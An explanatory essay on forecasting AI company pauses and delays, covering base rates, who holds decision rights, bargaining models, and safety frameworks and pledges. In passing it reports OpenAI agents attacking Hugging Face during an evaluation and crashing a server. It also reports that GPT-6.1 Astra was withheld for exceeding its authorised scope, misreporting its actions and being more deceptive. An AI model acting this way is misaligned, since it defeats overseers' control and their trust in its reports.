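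Some companies may never pause. The drug formula allows for this by multiplying the rate for a case with no events by the probability that the event is possible at all. If a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would never pause, its rate falls from 0.15 to 0.10. A longer record without a pause should raise that 30%, but only slowly. *Objective Bayes testing* finds that even when every observation is zero, the evidence for a model that includes this possibility grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

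### Counting smaller events

Holding back a finished model is a smaller step than pausing training, and it has happened more often. According to mtslive's *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reported that OpenAI also twice postponed a model meant for public download, the second time for extra safety checks.

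That makes three delayed models in roughly ten years, or 0.3 a year. The forecaster then needs the share of such delays that lead to a training pause. Before 2026, none of the three did, so Laplace's rule gives an estimate of 1/5, or 0.2. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.2 gives 0.06 training pauses a year for OpenAI.

The smaller events add data about delays, but using them to estimate the probability of a pause still depends on a prior. The two kinds of event also have different causes. A company can hold back a release because the product is not ready and cite safety as the reason, while a training pause leaves expensive computers underused. A delay also need not come before a pause. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, more than a month after the company had announced the training pause.

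### Borrowing from other industries

Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* gives the example of nuclear war, for which Laplace's rule would have put the chance at 50% in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The post recommends using the history of comparable cases to choose a lower starting probability.

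Makers of large passenger jets are a reasonable comparison for AI companies, because there are few of them and their products can kill people. Boeing and Airbus have dominated that market since the late 1990s. Boeing stopped producing the 737 MAX in January 2020, after two fatal crashes. If a careful count found no other such halt between 2000 and 2025, the rate would be one in 52 company-years. With a = 1, adding that halt and those 52 company-years to the AI companies' 5.5 company-years without a pause would lower the chance of a pause in the next 2.75 company-years from 33% to 9%.

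Regulators had grounded the 737 MAX ten months before Boeing stopped building it, and by then the company had hundreds of finished planes it could not deliver. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when a government bans a product than of voluntary restraint. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) points to nuclear power. Reactors shut down regularly for refuelling and inspection, so a forecaster who counted every stop would get a much higher rate of pauses.

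Since the choice of industry can change the forecast this much, a forecaster should choose the comparison cases before calculating their rates, and use more than one industry. It is also worth giving the borrowed cases less than full weight. Counting each aircraft company-year as a quarter of an AI company-year, and the halt as a quarter of an event, would raise the estimate from 9% to 16%.

A prior built on a borrowed base rate can mislead even when the rate is correct. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) examines a prior that had the right average for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, but put most of its weight much closer to zero. The resulting intervals contained the true value only about 10% of the time. A forecaster who borrows a 2% rate should check whether 2% is a typical value under the prior or an average of many near-zero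 rates and a few high ones.

### When conditions have changed

All these methods depend on the future resembling the record. A base rate deserves much less weight when a specific, datable change affects the decision. Such a change occurred on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to Forlini, the company's safety framework had committed it to pausing development at that threshold. Anyone who knew about the finding that day should have put the chance of a pause far above 33%. Outsiders learned of the finding only when OpenAI announced the pause, although they had known about the July incident for weeks.

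A real change at a company can also move a forecast in the wrong direction. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause training under certain conditions. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes Kaplan as saying "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". That week, a forecaster could reasonably have lowered their estimate of the chance of a pause, but Anthropic paused some of its training within six months.

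A forecaster who doubts that the base rate still applies can estimate the chance that conditions have changed and combine forecasts for the old and new conditions. If that chance is 30%, and a pause has a 10% probability under the old conditions and 60% under the new ones, the combined forecast is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 25%. This is better than putting a shorter record into the formula. Counting only a quarter of the 5.5 company-years raises the forecast with a = 1 from 33% to 67%, even if the change made pauses less likely, because with so little data the forecast depends almost entirely on the prior.

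Forecasters can easily abuse this freedom, because almost every week there is AI news that could plausibly be a turning point. Someone who expects drama can dismiss every base rate as out of date, and someone whose forecast fails can say afterwards that the world changed. Suppose a forecaster faces ten questions with a base rate of 10%, finds a reason to say 50% each time, and one of the ten events happens. Their average Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.09 they would have got by keeping to the base rate.

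The best protection against unwarranted adjustments is to write down in advance which developments would justify departing from the base rate, and to record both the base-rate forecast and the adjusted one every time. After twenty or thirty questions, the two sets of scores will start to show whether the adjustments helped.

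## Finding out who decides inside each company

A base rate describes how a company as a whole has tended to act. Forecasters can sometimes improve on it by finding out who holds the decision rights, meaning the authority to approve, delay or stop a particular step. Different people may control training a model, using it inside the company and releasing it to the public. Some people also have formal rights they could never use, and others have power that isn't written down.

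### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes how two groups share control of the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly own a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each, but cannot outvote the founders. Class N shares, mostly held by business partners, have almost no voting rights, and employees' Class E shares carry votes on only a few matters.

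The trust chooses four of the seven directors, but that does not guarantee it four votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's seats was vacant in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. If all six had sided with those who chose them, Amodei would have had the deciding vote, because the chief executive could break a tie. A forecaster should therefore check who is on the board as well as who has the right to appoint directors.

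It is still unclear from this who decides on a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus rules out any role for the trustees in daily management or strategy. They therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) could not tell from the prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar quoted in the article, had seen no explicit requirement that the board make that decision.

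The 2025 versions of Anthropic's safety policy left release decisions to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", another senior figure in the company. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* A board can normally overrule a chief executive, so Anthropic's could presumably order a delay. But if the board does not have to vote before a training run begins, it may hear about a problem only after the run has started.

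For a question about Anthropic's next release, Amodei's views should count for much more than the trustees'. The share structure matters more for forecasts covering several years. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. A falling-out among the founders could therefore give ordinary shareholders control of three board seats.

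### OpenAI

OpenAI's safety committee has a more explicit power to stop a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed to conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the directors of the company that builds the models. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

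Anthropic's directors have more freedom than OpenAI's to consider money in safety decisions. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue profit alongside a public purpose (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). OpenAI's company has the same form, but with the extra restriction on safety decisions. To oppose a delay, an OpenAI director would have to explain why it was bad for the mission, whereas an Anthropic director could openly argue that it would cost too much.

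According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group normally assesses a model's risks and makes a recommendation, and then Altman or someone he designates, rather than the committee, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved.

The committee's power over training and internal deployment is harder to establish. The memorandum gives it an "effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security, and its remit includes model development. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security" or the contract that creates the approval right. It is therefore unclear whether starting a large training run would need the committee's approval or count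 as an ordinary business decision.

The events before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that much more junior people can have the power in practice to stop something. Not For Private Gain reports that on 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity by the agents traced it to an evaluation but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier problems.

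*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent across the industry, not only at OpenAI, and recommended that each company create a board to oversee it.

Even the existence of a safety body can be disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. The team assessed catastrophic risks, and the company said it remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). When OpenAI fired three safety researchers, they addressed their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety.

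### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its chief executive answers to Alphabet's. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half of all shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. They could probably replace the directors, but neither is chief executive. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 named three internal councils that might review the response to a dangerous capability, but didn't make clear which would make the final decision. Alphabet could also delay a model for reasons that have little to do with Google DeepMind, such as the effect on Google's search business.

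Meta is simpler because Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive and chairman, controls a majority of shareholder votes, so no director can stay on the board against his wishes. Meta's 2025 safety framework left decisions about releasing models to a "leadership team" whose members it did not name. It also required the company to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, without specifying who would give the order.

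At xAI, Elon Musk holds both formal and effective power through his control of SpaceX. Forecasters can therefore easily tell who decides, but they still have to guess what one person will do, with no committee whose membership or habits might give a clue.

The public documents support the following map. Much of it is inference, especially for training and internal deployment.

| Developer | Release | Training | Internal deployment |
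|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer; the board could intervene | Probably the chief executive; the board could intervene | Probably the chief executive |
| OpenAI | Chief executive; the foundation's committee can halt a release | Probably the chief executive; the committee may have a veto | Unclear |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, under Alphabet's chief executive | Unclear | Unclear |
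| Meta | Leadership team, under Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Musk | Musk | Musk |

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of the OpenAI nonprofit had six members and the undisputed right to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November four of them dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

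People with no vote on OpenAI's board pushed it to reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was also OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and those shares would have been worth far less if everyone had left. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed the employees' letter. The board could have refused, but it might then have been left with hardly any staff.

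A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. It also found that the directors had acted within their authority and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The directors had far better information than any outside forecaster, but they still misjudged how the employees and Microsoft would react.

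Board members later described how the decision came about. Helen Toner, another of the four, said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever described sending the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board majority that was not obviously friendly to Altman.

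Outsiders could have foreseen part of this. Three directors had left the board earlier in 2023, and their public departures reduced a majority from five votes to four. A forecaster who noticed might reasonably have raised the probability of a dismissal from, say, 2% a year to 4%, but only someone who knew about the memo could have gone much higher. Whether Altman would return was a separate question that depended on what the employees and Microsoft wanted.

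### Three explanations for the same decision

*Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, sets out three ways to explain a government's actions, which apply just as well to a company's.

Under the rational actor model, an organisation behaves like one person who weighs costs and benefits and picks the best option. Suppose a company has finished an AI model and a rival has just released a better one. A forecaster using this approach would compare the sales lost by delaying release with the expected cost of an accident. It would hardly matter who was in charge, and the forecaster would expect two companies in the same position to do the same thing.

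Allison's second model explains actions as the output of routines. Soviet crews in Cuba built missile sites that American spy planes could easily recognise, although the operation was meant to be secret. A rational planner would have hidden the sites, but the crews used the standard layout from the Soviet Union, where they had not needed camouflage. For an AI company, this model predicts that the next release will go through much the same tests as the last one and take about as long, and that staff will miss dangers their procedures do not cover. OpenAI's response to the server crash in July fits the model well, since engineers normally fix the fault and resume work after a crash.

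In the third model, a decision results from bargaining between people with different interests and unequal power. The outcome may be something nobody proposed. For example, if the product head wants to release a model immediately and the safety head wants to wait three months, they might agree to give it to a few hundred selected customers. A forecaster using this model needs to know who takes part and what each person wants, and should change the forecast when one of them leaves.

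All three can explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI may have calculated that another incident would do it more harm than a delay. The model may have failed a test that every model has to pass. Or the safety staff may have gained influence after the Hugging Face attack and won an argument they would have lost in the spring.

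The explanations lead to different predictions about the next model that falls slightly short. If OpenAI was following a routine, it will withhold that model too. If it was weighing costs, it might release the model to keep up with a strong rival. If the safety staff won an argument, the result will depend on whether they are still there and have influence. A forecaster who believes the routine explanation might give a 90% chance of another delay, while one who thinks the safety staff won an argument, and has just seen the head of safety resign, might give 50%.

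Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that the bargaining model understates the power of the person at the top. Presidents choose most of the people they bargain with and decide whose advice to hear, and so do most chief executives. A head of safety whom Altman appointed and can replace is not independent of him in the way a foundation director is.

### Putting numbers on a bargain

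Suppose four people are arguing about how long to delay a release. A simple forecast of the result is the average of the delays they want, weighted by each person's influence:

| | Preferred delay in weeks | Weight if the chief executive dominates | Weight if the safety head is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safety head | 12 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Product head | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
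| Board | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Forecast delay | | 2.8 | 6.0 |

With the first set of weights, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.8 weeks. The second set gives 6 weeks. If the safety head has a veto and insists on the full delay, the result is 12 weeks. The four people's preferences are the same in all three cases, so the results differ only because of who has power.

A real veto will often produce a delay of less than 12 weeks. A safety head who expects to lose the job by holding out might accept six weeks, and one who cares more about a particular security fix than about the date might accept three if the company makes the fix.

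A forecaster can use these results to estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the delay will last at least four weeks. Suppose they give a 60% chance that the chief executive dominates, a 30% chance that the safety head is strong and a 10% chance that the safety head has a veto. Since the model is crude, they put the chance of a delay that long at 20%, 80% and 95% in the three cases. The forecast is then 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 46%. If the company later published a rule giving the safety head a veto, the forecast would rise to 95%.

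People can easily distort a weighted average by exaggerating what they want. If the safety head asked for 50 weeks instead of 12, the first forecast would rise from 2.8 weeks to 6.6, although nobody's influence had changed. The weighted median, which is the position with half the total weight on either side, avoids this. With the first set of weights, it stays at the chief executive's two weeks in both cases.

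### Bueno de Mesquita's models

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has built more elaborate models of this kind since the 1980s. The inputs are a list of the people who can affect a decision and each person's preferred outcome, potential influence and salience (how much they care about the issue compared with everything else). The computer then simulates rounds of bargaining in which people challenge each other, give way or form coalitions, until further rounds would change little.

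Salience can matter a great deal in a busy company. Suppose that, with the first set of weights, the chief executive is preoccupied with a share sale and has a salience of 0.4, while the safety head has 1, the product head 0.8 and the board 0.5. Multiplying influence by salience gives weights of 0.20, 0.10, 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. The average delay becomes 3.2 weeks (1.9 / 0.59) because the chief executive is using less of their influence.

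Bueno de Mesquita's supporters often say that his models are right 90% of the time. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, who reported in 1995 that forecasts made with an early version had been accurate about that often. But Feder gave a similar figure for the agency's ordinary analysis. The model's advantage was that its forecasts were more precise and hit the exact outcome about twice as often.

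Critics have found it hard to check these claims, because many of the forecasts were for governments or private clients and never became public. In a 2011 paper, Jason Scholz and colleagues tried to reconstruct the model and said that the published descriptions left important steps unclear. *The European Union Decides* (2006), a comparison of bargaining models on European legislation, found that simple averages of what the parties wanted did about as well as more complicated methods. This suggests that much of the accuracy comes from the experts who supply the inputs.

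That makes the models harder to use on AI companies. Experts on the European Union could interview officials about what each government wanted, but outsiders seldom know what a product head wants, let alone how much the chief executive listens, and a simulation cannot make up for the missing information. Like role-play exercises in which people act out the parties, the models are probably most useful for finding out which facts would change a forecast. In the example, learning whether the safety head has a veto is far more useful than learning whether the board wants a delay of five weeks or seven.

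### Do unusual structures bind?

Many people concluded from Altman's return that unusual corporate structures do not restrain AI companies. Other evidence supports this view. In 2021 Google ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more independence. In 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation, which was not widely known until the following year. Frontier companies also depend on investors for enormous sums and on researchers who can easily find other jobs, so a board that loses both has little left to govern, even if it keeps its formal powers.

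Anthropic's trust has faced similar doubts. Well before the listing, the blog AI Lab Watch argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. After the prospectus came out, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees supported them. A similar alliance of leaders and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

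The trustees may also be reluctant to confront the founders. Anthropic says it designed the trust to insulate trustees from any financial interest in the company, but the founders helped choose the first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The four trustees in office in October came from global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. A forecaster might expect them to act more readily against fraud or a reckless chief executive than over a disputed alignment test.

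OpenAI's committee provides the best evidence on the other side. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain reports that Kolter said there had been no pushback, but it could not find out when or why the committee had acted. These delays belong in the count of smaller events used to estimate base rates, but outsiders would not have known about them without the trial.

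The conditions that OpenAI accepted in 2025 also make some changes harder. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and the foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also reports that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, must not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board, but not the company's, in September 2026. The other directors still serve on both boards, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

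A legal scholar interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to relax any terms of the agreement that got in the way of a share listing. Such a request would show that the agreement has limits but also some force, since OpenAI would have to ask.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different decisions. Dismissing Altman threatened the jobs and savings of almost everyone at OpenAI, so they resisted. A delay of a few weeks does most employees very little harm, and some may welcome it. Forecasters should therefore give formal rights more weight when predicting short delays than when predicting a chief executive's removal or a permanent halt.

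A forecaster can estimate the effect of a formal right by breaking it into steps. Suppose Altman wants to release a model that may have a serious flaw. There is a 60% chance that the committee hears about the flaw in time, a 30% chance that it then thinks a delay is necessary, a 70% chance that it then formally asks for one, and a 90% chance that the release is then delayed. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that the committee delays the release. Kolter's testimony is a reason to set the last two numbers fairly high. The weeks before the Hugging Face attack are a reason to lower the first, particularly for models still in testing, because the committee is made up of part-time directors and has no known staff of its own.

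## Using safety policies and past promises as evidence

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and the company's safety framework sets out when it is supposed to do so. Twelve companies had published such a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Each framework is in effect a company's forecast of its own behaviour, and outsiders have to decide how far to believe it.

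### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks begin with a capability threshold, a description of abilities that would make a model too risky to handle in the ordinary way. The company tests its models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must take precautions, such as tighter security or blocking certain requests, and someone decides whether the precautions are good enough to go ahead.

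OpenAI uses two thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

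Companies have discretion at every stage. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as flexible. Only seven of the twelve policies commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, so a weak test could leave a dangerous model below the threshold. OpenAI has to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the company never specified a level of assurance and so had not committed to much. Company leaders may also be able to override the decision itself. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

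It also helps to check exactly what a company has promised. xAI's policy had conditions for halting a model's deployment but, by METR's count, none for halting its development. All twelve policies allow for revision.

### Clauses about competitors

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks refer to rivals' models when setting precautions. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press for regulation in the US.

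OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 that lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival's model has High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection, as long as this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to stay more protective than the rival. Meta built a comparison with rivals into its thresholds, which depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival had already released an equally capable model, Meta's might never reach the threshold.

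Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little when an equally dangerous model is available without them. Williams and colleagues reply that companies can seldom know whether a competitor's model is equally dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic could not tell whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold, and it would have had far less information about a competitor's model. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds to the total harm. If several companies' policies let them relax safeguards when a competitor lacks them, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards.

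Such a clause lets a company drop a precaution while still following its policy. A forecaster could therefore give a 95% chance that OpenAI will comply with its framework but only a 75% chance that it will keep its current safeguards.

### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier set of promises. In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined them in 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They agreed on 76% of them, and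 the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 67%.

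A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and details of security arrangements could help thieves. Suppose 60% of companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, and one in five of those publishes evidence of it. If a company has published no such evidence, the chance that it has a programme is still (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4), or 55%.

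Scores can also be too generous. The commitment on watermarking and tracing AI-generated images and sound had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies made no models that produce images or sound, so they met it automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

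OpenAI's 83% is not the chance that it will keep its next promise. Some of the indicators take companies almost no effort to meet. For example, all sixteen companies describe what their models can do, which they would do anyway to attract customers. Forecasters mostly want to know about promises that could cost a company months of revenue, and the scores provide little evidence about those.

### Which promises have lasted

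The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to early June. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds.

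Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long favoured aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that publish their model weights. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the grades, but they matter less when judging whether companies have weakened their pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

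Anthropic made the biggest change when it dropped its pause pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the old policy, the company would stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. In the new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is instead organised around a roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and by 8 July the company was on *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

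OpenAI's April 2025 revision made the framework stricter in one respect and looser in others. It gave more attention to misaligned models operating inside the company, but it also added the competitor clause and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found the company's reasons for removing persuasion unconvincing. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework again. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but the company was still working on the rules.

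Google DeepMind has both loosened and tightened its framework. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of some precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, though it kept a narrower clause that lets it adjust security if rivals' public models are just as capable and less secure. The September version also covers manipulation and misalignment. A single revision can strengthen one promise and delete another, so a question about whether a company will "weaken its framework" is much harder to settle than one about a particular clause.

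### Multiplying three chances

Before a written promise affects what a company does, the promise has to survive, the company has to decide that it applies, and the company then has to keep it. The chance that all three happen is:

> chance the policy stays in force × chance the company judges the trigger met × chance it then acts as written

Suppose a company has promised to halt training if a model reaches a dangerous threshold. A forecaster gives a 70% chance that the promise is still in force when it matters, a 50% chance that the company judges the threshold met within the year, and an 80% chance that it then halts. Although the promise sounds absolute, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a halt is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.28, or 28%.

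The four weakened pause pledges provide a rough check on the 70%. By June 2026 the four companies had been publishing frameworks for a combined total of about 8.5 years, so pledges were weakened at a rate of 0.47 per company per year. At that rate, a pledge would have a 63% chance of lasting a year unchanged. The true rate could be higher, because the 8.5 years include time after companies had weakened their pledges. But the four decisions were not independent, and a weakened pledge may still have some force.

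Companies' judgements about triggers have sometimes been cautious. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it knew whether the model needed them. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it confirmed them on 1 September. A forecaster who waits for proof that a model is dangerous may therefore put the second number too low. But outsiders rarely hear about borderline results that a company decided were below a threshold, so the public cases probably make companies look more cautious than they are.

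Whether a company "acts as written" can be a matter of degree. After the August announcement, OpenAI kept many Astra workloads on hold, but some Astra training continued because it already met the new security requirements. OpenAI also required monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. It admitted that the extra security had brought great cost and delays to its research, which suggests that it was acting on its commitments.

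A competitor clause lowers the last probability, 80%. If there is a 40% chance that a rival releases a comparable model without equal safeguards, and a 30% chance that the company then uses the clause to avoid halting, the 80% falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3), or about 70%, and the overall forecast falls to 25%.

The three chances also tend to rise and fall together. A company under heavy commercial pressure is more likely to rewrite its policy, to decide that a test result is below the threshold and to find a reason not to act. Suppose a forecaster thinks heavy and light pressure are equally likely:

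| | Light pressure | Heavy pressure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stays in force | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Company judges the trigger met | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Company acts as written | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The correct forecast is 35%. Multiplying the three averages gives 28%, which is too low because the favourable conditions tend to occur together. Finding out how much pressure the company is under would move the forecast to either 60% or 10%, a far bigger change than this correction.

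### GPT-6.1 Astra

The chain would have produced a poor forecast for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld in September 2026. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). A forecaster at the start of September would have found the policy in force and the Critical threshold for cybersecurity already met. But that threshold only required stronger safeguards, which OpenAI was preparing so that it could release Astra. The forecaster might reasonably have put the chance that the framework would stop the October release at 5%.

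OpenAI withheld the model for a different reason. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, these cover whether a model stays within its authorised scope and how it reports its actions. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model did not check back for further directions. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. None of these covers an ordinary tendency to deceive users or exceed instructions, so the decision seems to have depended on an internal standard that outsiders could not read.

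The chain covers only actions that a policy causes, so a forecaster has to add the chance that the company does the same thing for another reason. In August, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. If a forecaster had therefore given a 15% chance of a delay over alignment, the total probability would have been 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%. The Brier score would have been 0.65 instead of 0.90, which is still poor. Even so, a recent statement about current practice would have helped more than the framework.

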